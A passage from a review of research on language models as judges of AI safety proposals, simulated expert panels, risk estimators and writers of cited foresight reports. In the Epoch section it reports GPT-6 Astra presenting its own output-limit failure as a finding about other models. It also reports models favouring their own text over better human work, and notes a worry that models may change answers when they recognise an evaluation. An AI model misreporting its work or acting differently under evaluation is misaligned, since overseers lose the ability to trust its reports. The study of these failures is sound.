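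### Choosing between AI safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested priority judgements on a subject closer to AI risk by measuring whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety evaluation had never tried. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal was scored by four of them, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

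The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person preferred the same one an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and chance could explain the scores of the other 18 models.

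Even Fable 5's 60% may be luck, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one scoring that high. But its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which makes pure luck less likely. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

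Part of the problem was that the models used the wrong criterion. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but when both proposals answered the same question, the models often chose the one that answered it better. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from those 18 pairs, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points.

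The models' preferences also depended on details that should not matter. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which tests models as judges of research ideas, reports the same weakness. Ten of its 11 judges kept their verdict after a swap in 71% to 93% of comparisons, but GPT-4o did so in only 45%. Prompt wording can have an even larger effect. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B caught 5% of the proposals that experts considered unsound with a standard prompt. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 56% but also rejected a quarter of the sound ones.

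List order can also affect people's rankings, which is why the conservation scanners hand out their list in three different orders. Anyone using a model to rank risks could similarly shuffle the list, reword the prompt and check whether the same risks stay on top. Marchi and Corbetta gave each model their prompt twice but kept only one full answer, so the stability of those rankings is unknown.

Judging proposals and ranking risks both mean choosing among plausible items when no result will settle the matter soon. But a good proposal must also be feasible and use a sound method, while a risk can be severe even if nobody yet knows how to study it. Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs with a clear favourite, whereas the risks at the top of an expert list are often nearly tied. A low score on their benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a model would rank risks such as cyberattacks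 and disinformation. It is better evidence that a model can write plausible items without being able to choose among them, because Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal in the benchmark but did not reliably beat chance at picking the researchers' favourites.

Models do much better when experiments can show who is right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks. Each model designed a series of experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human attempts with less than half the compute (a factor of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, Sherburn chose the research problems in advance, and every experiment gave the model feedback on its last idea. People who rank emerging risks have to decide which problems deserve attention, and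 they may wait ten years to learn whether they were right.

### Experts disagree too

Experts may be a poor standard for judging the models. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers in TASTE agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The 77% figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for strong confidence and a wide gap in scores. On an ordinary pair, an expert might predict a colleague's choice no better than the models did.

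Agreement across all judgements fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after it. It rose only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. This suggests that experts have some idea of when their own rankings are reliable, so it may be worth publishing a panel's confidence alongside its priorities.

Time pressure may have made both the researchers and Fable 5 look worse. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* (2026) estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web.

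The pandemic experts were not unanimous either. Song and colleagues describe agreement on the top ideas as high, but the highest agreement score was 0.626 on a scale from one third to 1, which is below the midpoint. The AI-risk experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues also named widely different risks as their top concerns.

Some of this disagreement is error. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements in TASTE to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty. A single ranking from a model doesn't show these differences in expectations and weighting, which a decision maker may need to know about.

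Experts may also favour risks that affect their own work. Deskilling threatens lung specialists' competence and the training they provide, and 57% of those surveyed worked in academic or university hospitals. They may rate deskilling highly because they understand how easily these skills fade or because the skills are their own, and an opinion survey can't distinguish between these reasons. AI was still uncommon in most of their workplaces, so few of them can have seen it cause deskilling.

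Expert panels can be biased, so a model's ranking isn't wrong just because it differs from theirs. But bias in a panel isn't evidence for the model's ranking either. If a model ranks misdiagnosis first and specialists rank deskilling first, both choices need evidence. The specialists could start with the colonoscopy study, while supporting the model's choice would require error rates from clinical use.

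## Simulated expert panels and numerical risk estimates

In the lung-medicine study, each model scored each risk once, without access to the others' answers. Simulated Delphi panels add feedback and revision among persona agents. Their answers are often close to those of human experts when the question is narrow and the researchers supply the evidence. The panels do worse on open-ended quantities and distant dates, and their agents agree with one another more readily than people do.

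The main attraction of simulated panels is that they are fast and cheap. In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz estimate that a three-round human Delphi study takes three to four months. Their simulated panel took 11 minutes and $11 in computing costs to answer the questions from one human study on cyber risk.

### How a model-run Delphi works

Lorenz and Fritz keep the structure of the human method but give every role to a language model:

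1. The researchers write a profile for each panellist. The five cyber-risk profiles included a malware analyst, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer, each with a different background and way of reasoning.
2. Each persona receives the same question and evidence, and separately returns a best estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
3. A model acting as mediator summarises the spread of the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
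4. Each persona reads the summary and either keeps its estimate or changes it.
5. A program combines the final estimates, using the mean or, if a few very high answers would distort the mean, the median.

Suppose five personas first estimate a probability at 20%, 25%, 30%, 30% and 60%, which gives a mean of 33%. The mediator reports that one estimate is much higher than the rest, and the persona that gave it lowers it to 35%. The mean is now 28%, and the panel appears to agree much more closely. This is an improvement only if the 60% was a mistake. If it was based on a fact that the other four personas had overlooked, they should have raised their estimates instead.

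### Tests with known answers

Risk models need numbers that nobody can look up, such as the probability that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital succeeds. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested their panels on similar numbers that are already known, the success rates of AI agents on three published cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one agent's score, gave the panel the other scores with a description of each agent, and asked it to estimate the hidden score. The table compares the panels' errors with the errors from guessing the average of the other scores.

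| Benchmark | GPT-5.1: correlation with true scores | GPT-5.1: mean error (points) | Claude Opus 4.1: correlation | Claude Opus 4.1: mean error (points) | Simple average: mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 5.7 | 0.95 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 4.5 | 0.98 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 5.6 | 0.93 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The estimates were also well calibrated. When Lorenz and Fritz grouped predictions of similar size and compared each group's average with the true average, the typical gap was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. The personas' plausible ranges were less well calibrated, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

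Memorization doesn't explain these results. Two of the benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended. On Cybench, which is older, the models were off by 19 and 13 points when they had to recall the scores without context, about three to four times their errors as panels.

But the panels relied heavily on knowing which AI systems were stronger. When the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, the panels' predictions for Cybench and CyberGym no longer rose with the true scores. Revealing the agents' names restored most of the accuracy, since the panels could then place the agent whose score was withheld between agents they knew. On CyberGym, the largest error came when that agent had outperformed every agent in the evidence. An emerging risk is more like this case, because there are few familiar risks to compare it with.

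The benchmark test also used only one round of estimates, so it can't show whether feedback and revision, the steps that make the procedure a Delphi, improve accuracy.

### Estimates of cyber risk

The closest comparison with experts on AI risk is in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), which presents risk models for nine types of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage from a successful attack. For one of these models, a panel of nine security experts estimated how the factors would change as AI became more capable. They answered twice, with a discussion in between.

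Five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then estimated the same factors in a single round, because early trials had shown that a second round made little difference to quality. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because the two groups had limited room to disagree. Both started from the same baseline figures for a world without AI help, and a probability can't exceed 100%. Quantities have no such upper limit, and the human experts also differed more from one another when estimating them.

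Errors in the quantities matter because the model multiplies them. If a simulated panel puts the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage at half the experts' figures, its total risk will be an eighth of theirs, even if the probabilities are identical. Murray and colleagues found that human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times larger than the simulated ones.

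The simulated experts were also inconsistent. The researchers described each level of AI capability by the hardest test task that the AI could solve, and told the simulated experts that it could solve all the easier ones too. The estimated risk should therefore never fall as the tasks get harder, but for some factors it did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have responded to how relevant each task seemed, or that the difficulty ranking may have been wrong. The human experts saw all the task descriptions at once, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates. They also made mistakes. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer for every task.

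For the other eight types of attack, Murray and colleagues relied on simulated estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values. In two of the nine risk models, current AI appeared to reduce the total risk. The personas argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average further. The way a model expresses uncertainty can therefore help turn an estimated increase in risk into an estimated decrease.

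Lorenz and Fritz later put the same questions to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 in two rounds. For the most capable AI, the human experts' median estimate was 30 attackers, up from a baseline of 10. GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. The two models gave much the same reasons, including law enforcement and a saturated market, so their written reasons don't account for the more than sixfold difference. Both papers used the same nine experts, so the later one is a new test only of the models.

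Disagreement also grew for later dates in a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. By 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Simulated panels are easy to update. When Lorenz and Fritz added measurements made after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%, though nobody yet knows whether the new figures are more accurate.

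### Lower scores in a security review

Models can also rank risks in much the same order as people but give them very different scores. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared risk scores from 50 professionals and five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using a description of a fictional company's security practices, they scored the risk from 0 to 10 in each of 18 areas, such as backups, access rights and staff training. The models answered independently, without personas or feedback.

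The models' average score was 1.94 and the professionals' was 3.60. The correlation between them across the 18 areas was 0.81, so both groups tended to give higher scores to the same areas. But a high correlation is little help in deciding which risks need action. If the company had investigated every area with an average score of 3 or more, it would have covered 17 of the 18 areas using the professionals' scores but only three using the models'.

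The models gave lower risk scores than people did, and Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. But nobody knows the correct scores for a fictional company, and most of this company's practices were good, so low scores may have been reasonable. Only 21 of the 50 participants worked in information security, and four were interns or juniors. Inexperience doesn't explain the gap, though, because it was wider for the senior staff and specialists, who averaged 3.87.

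The direction of the difference between models and experts depends on the task, so raising every model's scores would not reliably correct for it. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 1.73 in the security review, less than half the professionals' score, but on the cyber-risk questions its estimate of the number of attackers was almost six times the experts'.

### Why simulated agreement can be false confidence

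Agreement in a human panel carries some weight because its members have different training and experience, whereas a simulated panel can agree simply because its members are copies of one model. The pilot study *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* is an extreme example. It took 180 questions about the future of AI in pathology from an earlier Delphi study, in which 24 experts had agreed on 78% of them. In 2024 it put each question five times to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and treated each model's five answers as a panel. These panels agreed on 83% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model and its temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary.

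Llama 3's answers agreed with one another 100% of the time at a temperature of zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. This included all 39 questions that had divided the experts. Its answers differed significantly from the experts' on 46% of the questions. The researchers warn that such agreement measures a model's consistency, not its accuracy.

They also found that models matched the experts better at higher temperatures, which they attribute to greater creativity. A simpler possible explanation is that a statistical test is unlikely to detect a difference with only five scattered answers, so a model can appear to match the experts just because its answers vary widely.

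Giving each copy a different persona changes the estimates less than switching the model does. On the cyber-risk questions, first-round estimates from different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while those from the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz also tested replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", and the estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points.

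The mathematics of averaging shows why this matters. If each of n panellists has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With five independent panellists, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.9, it falls only to 0.92σ², and with a hundred personas it would still be about 0.90σ². The larger panel would look more authoritative but be hardly more accurate than one persona.

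Feedback can lead a persona to abandon a correct reading of a question. One cyber-risk question was about the average ransom. Its worksheet gave a figure of $550,000 for victims who pay and noted that 30% of victims pay. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, and the human experts answered it that way. Four of the five Opus 4.1 personas instead multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported that one expert's estimate was notably higher, the fifth persona called itself "an outlier on the high side" and cut its answer to $275,000.

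The personas' written reasons did not mention the multiplication, which Lorenz and Fritz found only in the models' reasoning logs. Anyone who read just the panel's published reasons would have seen growing agreement and no sign of the error. Clarifying the question solved the problem, and every persona's first estimate for the least capable AI was then within 6% of $550,000. But the researchers knew to look for an ambiguity because they had human answers to compare with, which they would not have if the panel had replaced the experts.

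Human experts also move towards the group's average, so this convergence is partly a weakness of the Delphi method. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first-round estimates and the disagreement between different models, because the final spread is too narrow.

### Copies of individual experts

If generic profiles add little variety, a more ambitious option is to have the model imitate real people. Mueller, Thoring and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 in *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* (2024). In 2021, twenty experts had rated the likelihood of 23 scenarios about the office of the future on a scale from −2 to +2. The researchers first gave GPT-4 each expert's field and asked it to rate the same scenarios. The average ratings of the simulated and human groups correlated at 0.64.

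They then tried to create a "digital twin" of each expert by adding the person's name, position and years of experience to the prompt and telling GPT-4 to draw on whatever that person had published. Across 433 pairs of ratings, the correlation between the experts and their twins was only 0.11, and Cohen's kappa was 0.12, which is close to chance agreement.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the twins lacked tacit knowledge, which experts gain through practice and seldom write down. This is plausible, but the study can't separate it from random variation in the experts' own answers. An expert who rated the same scenario again a month later might give a different answer, and we can't expect a twin to match an expert's ratings more closely than the expert would. The group averages matched better partly because averaging cancels such individual variation.

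The simulated group's ratings also varied too little. Their standard deviation for a scenario averaged 0.47, compared with 1.13 for the human experts. The simulated group gave the lowest rating, "very unlikely", once in 420 votes, while the humans gave it 41 times. Giving it so rarely would be a serious fault in a horizon scan, where a panel has to reject most of the issues it considers.

GPT-4 always gave a reason for its rating and usually defended it. The experts commented only about a quarter of the time, but they sometimes questioned the assumptions behind a scenario. Mueller and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid panel, in which simulated experts add perspectives and people can see which contributions came from a model.

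### A simulated panel on the future of generative AI

Other researchers have used no human experts. In *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), GPT-4o-mini played both the organiser and the panel. A program gave each simulated expert a random nationality, education and field of experience. The experts answered open questions, the organiser turned their answers into survey items for them to score from 1 to 5, and the results led to new open questions. A filter removed questions that were too similar to others. The researchers ran this process for five rounds and repeated it three times.

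The panel's main themes were geopolitical tension, economic inequality, regulation and ethics. These are reasonable but familiar subjects. The researchers did not assess whether the panel's consensus was valid, and they had no human panel or later events to check the themes against. Repeating the process can show whether the same themes return, but a model with a fixed set of common ideas would pass that test easily. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the starting conditions and on what the model learned before its training ended.

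Answers to the ransom question suggest that simulated experts can show the bandwagon effect, since the Opus 4.1 persona gave up the intended reading of the question after learning only that its estimate was unusual. This weakens the argument that simulated experts avoid the effect because no panellist has a stronger personality than another.

### Objections and replies

Specialists in risk modelling are divided over simulated experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed them. Some participants objected that the approach is new and has little evidence behind it. Simulated experts' estimates of catastrophic risk cannot be checked against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened.

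Human experts can't fill this gap either, because a model that matches one panel may not match another, as with the two human panels in *Scalable Delphi*. Jackson and colleagues also cite research in which models favoured subjects well covered in their training data. They worry about circularity too, since AI systems would be estimating the dangers of AI systems. More capable models might recognise an evaluation and change their answers. Policymakers might also give even accurate estimates less weight than the judgement of recognised experts.

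Supporters reply that without simulated experts there would often be no estimate. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity, and their time is expensive. Risk models can require thousands of estimates, far more than a human panel can supply. This scarcity is a good reason to test simulated experts, but doesn't show that their estimates are right.

The more persuasive reply is that researchers can check parts of a risk model even if they can't check the whole. For example, a controlled trial can measure how much an AI system helps novices with one task, and researchers can compare the result with the panel's estimate for that step. Jackson and colleagues recommend structured procedures and hybrid panels, which would let people concentrate on the estimates that matter most or have the least evidence while models handle the many routine ones. The ransom example suggests that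 people should also check how the models interpret each question.

### Estimating a risk and finding one

Except for the panel on generative AI, all of these simulated panels answered questions that people had already chosen. The cyber-risk project worked the same way. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the researchers first combine types of attacker, target and method, then select the most relevant combinations, and only then begin estimating. A panel could therefore give accurate estimates for all nine selected types of attack and still not warn of a type that was left out.

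Any total from such a project is therefore likely to be too low, as participants at the workshop pointed out. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also do not claim that their method suits diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour-market disruption. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, many of the systemic risks that the agents listed are of this kind.

The little evidence on new ideas comes from the office study, where GPT-4 wrote 30 variations on existing scenarios. Two researchers agreed that eight were at least innovative, including two that were very innovative. However, people had supplied the themes, and the researchers did not compare the variations with the experts' ideas.

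Once a scan has produced a shortlist, simulated panels could still help by estimating how many people a risk might affect or how quickly it might grow, and by updating those estimates whenever new evidence appears. But they need a good briefing, and the issues a horizon scan looks for are often too new for anyone to write one.

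## Foresight reports and use in organisations

A foresight report can give a simulated panel the briefing it needs, provided someone can write it while the issue is still new. Most comparisons of agents and experts on AI risk have covered lists, rankings or estimates. No known study compares a complete agent-written foresight report on AI risk with an expert one, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from tests of agents on other research work, audits of their citations, and organisations that already use AI for foresight.

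### What a report adds to a list

A report has to make a case for each risk, while a risk list can state each one in a single sentence. For example, Fröhling and colleagues' agents warned that disputes over griefbots would overload the courts. To include this risk in a report, its author would need to find out whether any court has heard such a dispute, and cite any ruling. The author would also have to explain how a few disputes could become enough to slow down the courts, and what might prevent that, such as a law that settles who controls a dead person's data.

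The reader, perhaps an official in a justice ministry, also needs to know why this risk should come before the others and what to do about it. The report might advise the ministry to count griefbot cases each year and to review the law if the count passes a set number. If a report covers 60 risks at equal length, the official has to work out which ones to address first.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) treats reporting as the last of five stages in a scan. At this stage, scanners tell decision makers their conclusions, how good the evidence is and how urgently someone needs to act.

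Readers must also be able to check the evidence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues for linking every key claim in an agent's report to specific evidence, keeping contradictions visible and making the links quick to check. A log of the agent's searches is not enough, because it shows which pages the agent opened but not which of them support a given claim.

Even perfect links to sources would support only part of a foresight report, because no source can prove a prediction. If a report cites a ruling to prove that one family went to court over a griefbot, and then predicts that such cases will overload the courts by 2035, readers have to judge the prediction by its reasoning.

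### Tests on an organisation's own work

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has tested whether models can do its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Several tasks called for skills similar to those used in horizon scanning, such as deciding which results matter and writing them up briefly, though none was a horizon scan. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

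Epoch marked the results against the criteria it applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. An agent that lists plausible risks but gives no usable advice would have a similar weakness.

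*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports another round that Epoch published on 17 November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models met the contractor standard for analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capabilities.

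On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. An agent could make the same mistake in a horizon scan. If its search tool found few pages in Portuguese, for instance, it might report that Brazil has few AI incidents.

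Fable 5.1 also had trouble selecting what to include in a graphic. Given many examples of Epoch's style, it put so much information into one graphic that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer produced a simple chart for the same task.

In November, Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If an organisation has an agent combine the agent's draft with an expert's, the agent could discard the expert's best paragraphs, and an editor who saw only the combined version would not know.

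These results are a limited guide to what agents can do. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Leaving out this task makes the models' failure on all the remaining ones less surprising. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, one lucky or unlucky result could also move a model's average by several points. Fable 5.2's 17-point lead in November is probably too large to be luck alone. Its score is also well above the 65% that Fable 5.1 reached in October, so conclusions about any one model may not last long.

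### Whether the citations support the claims

Agents that write research reports usually attach links to their claims, but a working link doesn't mean the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with the pages it cited. The researchers checked whether each link opened, and a language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. To calibrate this judge, the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

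The table shows the results for seven of the 11 commercial models.

| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
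| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

In a scan of 15 issues with four cited claims each, about 14 of the 60 claims would lack support at Opus 4.5's rate, and about 31 at GPT-5.4's. A reader who clicked on a few of the models' links would probably still have found them convincing, since nearly all of them worked and most led to relevant pages. Opus 4.6 scored lower than the older Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 lower than the older GPT-5.2.

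Accuracy also fell as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, such as web searches, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims, compared with 17% when they allowed 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the models had more information than they could combine accurately. This is a concern for horizon scanning, which depends on searching widely.

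However, the method probably overstates the errors. It checks each sentence against each cited page separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages and cites both could fail both checks. Agents that read more pages probably write more sentences like this, which could explain part of the drop. The method also assumes that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it, including any of the agent's own comments. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and an unsupported claim may still be true.

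The size of the test is also unclear. The paper reports 130 research questions, but the percentages of questions that produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible for 130 questions with one report each. They fit a set of 30.

Other audits produced different figures, though most also found serious problems. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, depending on the system. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models and research agents invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. It also summarises two other benchmarks. In one, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94% of those from Claude with search. In the other, which used 100 tasks based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65%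 for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

*ReportBench* (2025) gives examples of two kinds of error. OpenAI Deep Research correctly described the method of a real paper but credited it to a researcher who had published on the same subject and was not one of its authors. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a web page that did not exist. A reader who follows the links will see at once that a page is missing, but may never notice that a researcher's name is wrong.

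A report can also mislead by leaving out one side of an argument. Venkit found that answers from "deep research" modes were less overconfident than those from ordinary AI search, but still highly one-sided on debatable questions. Where experts disagree about a risk, a one-sided report could leave officials unaware of the dispute.

Onweller and colleagues did not audit any reports written by people. People also make citation mistakes, so the results can't show whether experts would make fewer. To compare whole foresight reports, researchers could give an agent and an expert panel the same brief and deadline, and have an editor put both reports into the same format. Checkers would test the citations in both. Officials would then read the reports without knowing who wrote which and say what they would do in response to each, and experts would judge whether those responses were sensible.

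### What foresight practitioners report

Evidence from organisations consists mostly of users' opinions. In mid-2025, the World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, recruiting them through their own networks and that of the Dubai Future Foundation. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), the World Economic Forum's white paper on the survey, reports that two-thirds of the experts already used AI in their foresight work. Of these users, 69% applied it to analysing or grouping trends, 63% to developing scenarios and 60% to horizon scanning.

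Of everyone surveyed for the white paper, about 40% used AI for horizon scanning and 46% for trend analysis. The World Economic Forum's summary article, *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future*, gives 60% to 69% as the share of all participants who use AI in early research, but the white paper's percentages cover only those who use AI.

According to the article, practitioners see AI at this stage as good at gathering and summarising information but "incapable of true judgement". Consistent with that view, 39% named saving time as a benefit, more than named any other, while only 7% mentioned better quality or wider scope. One practitioner estimated that AI tools speed up the work by about 10% to 15%. That is much less than one would expect from comparing the months a panel takes with the minutes a model takes, probably because people still have to check the output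 and do the rest of the work.

Among those who had used AI for foresight, 43% called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of those who had not. The white paper attributes this gap to experience. People's opinions of AI may also affect whether they use it, since those who tried it and found it useless may have stopped, and those who expect little from it may never start.

Many respondents found AI-generated material shallow or derivative. Some pointed out that English-language and Western sources dominate it, which could hide weak signals from other regions. Several worried about losing their own skill at spotting patterns if they relied on AI too much.

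In the private sector, 93% of respondents said they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 53% in the public sector, where rules on security and confidentiality also restrict what staff can give to a model. About half of all respondents used only standard products. Very few had built AI into the whole process, with agents or other tools that collect and analyse signals automatically. The white paper lists several custom systems, including one that processes news from many sources and another that monitors global supply chains, but its descriptions don't cover how well they work.

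These answers describe how foresight professionals used AI in mid-2025 and what they thought of it. They can't establish whether AI made scans more accurate, and they predate the models of late 2026.

### Two documented uses

One of the better-documented cases is a workshop in Borås, Sweden, where ten managers from a municipal energy and environmental company used ChatGPT 3.5 to write scenarios about the future of recycling (Persson, Amann and colleagues, *Co-Creating the Future with AI*). The managers first split into two groups and discussed scenarios that the researchers had prepared with the same model. Each group then chose how a set of trends would develop, such as whether energy would be cheap or expensive and whether public bodies or private companies would handle waste.

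While the managers listened to a presentation, a facilitator turned each group's choices into a prompt, and ChatGPT wrote a scenario set in 2045. The facilitators revised the scenarios with the managers, who discussed what each one would mean for the company. The company based its roadmap and strategy work on their notes.

Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average scores were 4.3 for whether ChatGPT had added value, 3.8 for whether they felt ownership of the scenario they had helped create, and 3.5 for whether the method was clear. Only three of the six thought a scenario they had worked on captured the future best, so taking part did not make everyone favour their own group's ideas.

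The ratings suggest that the managers liked the process, but Persson and colleagues did not compare it with a workshop without ChatGPT, or the scenarios with any that foresight experts had written alone. Much of ChatGPT's published text restates the trends in the prompt. One group had asked for a future with more reuse and recycling, but its scenario doesn't mention the increase and describes both as more difficult. ChatGPT also presented at least one trend as positive that some managers considered negative, but this mismatch was useful because it started a discussion.

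The second case is at an earlier stage. In Brazil, the Evandro Chagas National Institute of Infectious Diseases coordinates VigIA, a project to find out whether an AI-assisted horizon-scanning system for infectious diseases is feasible. The project's review, by Miles and colleagues, includes a small trial from 2024 in which they asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot what types of weak signals could give early warning of disease outbreaks. Copilot suggested looking for a rise in fever cases in emergency departments, mentions of symptoms on social media, a sudden increase in mosquito activity, and mass bird deaths.

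Miles and colleagues then asked Copilot which weak signals might predict a disease spreading beyond the initial outbreak. Copilot gave almost the same answer, although they note that spread depends more on factors such as travel, population density and social breakdown. They recommend using chatbots to supplement expert views on which signals to watch, with people checking for errors and adapting the results to the organisation. One exchange with a 2024 chatbot is weak evidence about current agents, and the trial did not test whether any of the suggested signals would have given an earlier warning.

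Neither case produced a measured gain in the quality of foresight. The evidence is firmer for the system that ranked articles for the health and quantum-technology scans, because researchers could count the relevant articles. But that count only helps assess what people should read, not which issues they should choose or what they should advise.

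## Why agents over-generate, miss context and misrank, and which remedies have been tested

The article-ranking system reduced how much people had to read, but an agent that writes its own list of risks gives them more to read, because someone has to check every item for repetition, missing context and unsupported ranking. Researchers have measured the repetition in some detail, though mostly on subjects other than AI risk. Several of the remedies for missing context and misranking have only been proposed.

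### Why long lists repeat themselves

A model generally writes as many risks as the prompt requests. In the lung-medicine study, all five models returned exactly ten. The CrossConnect prompt required 25, so a model with only eight good ones could not stop there. The Futures Wheel multiplies the items further. Extra items are easy to generate, but they tend to resemble the earlier ones.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

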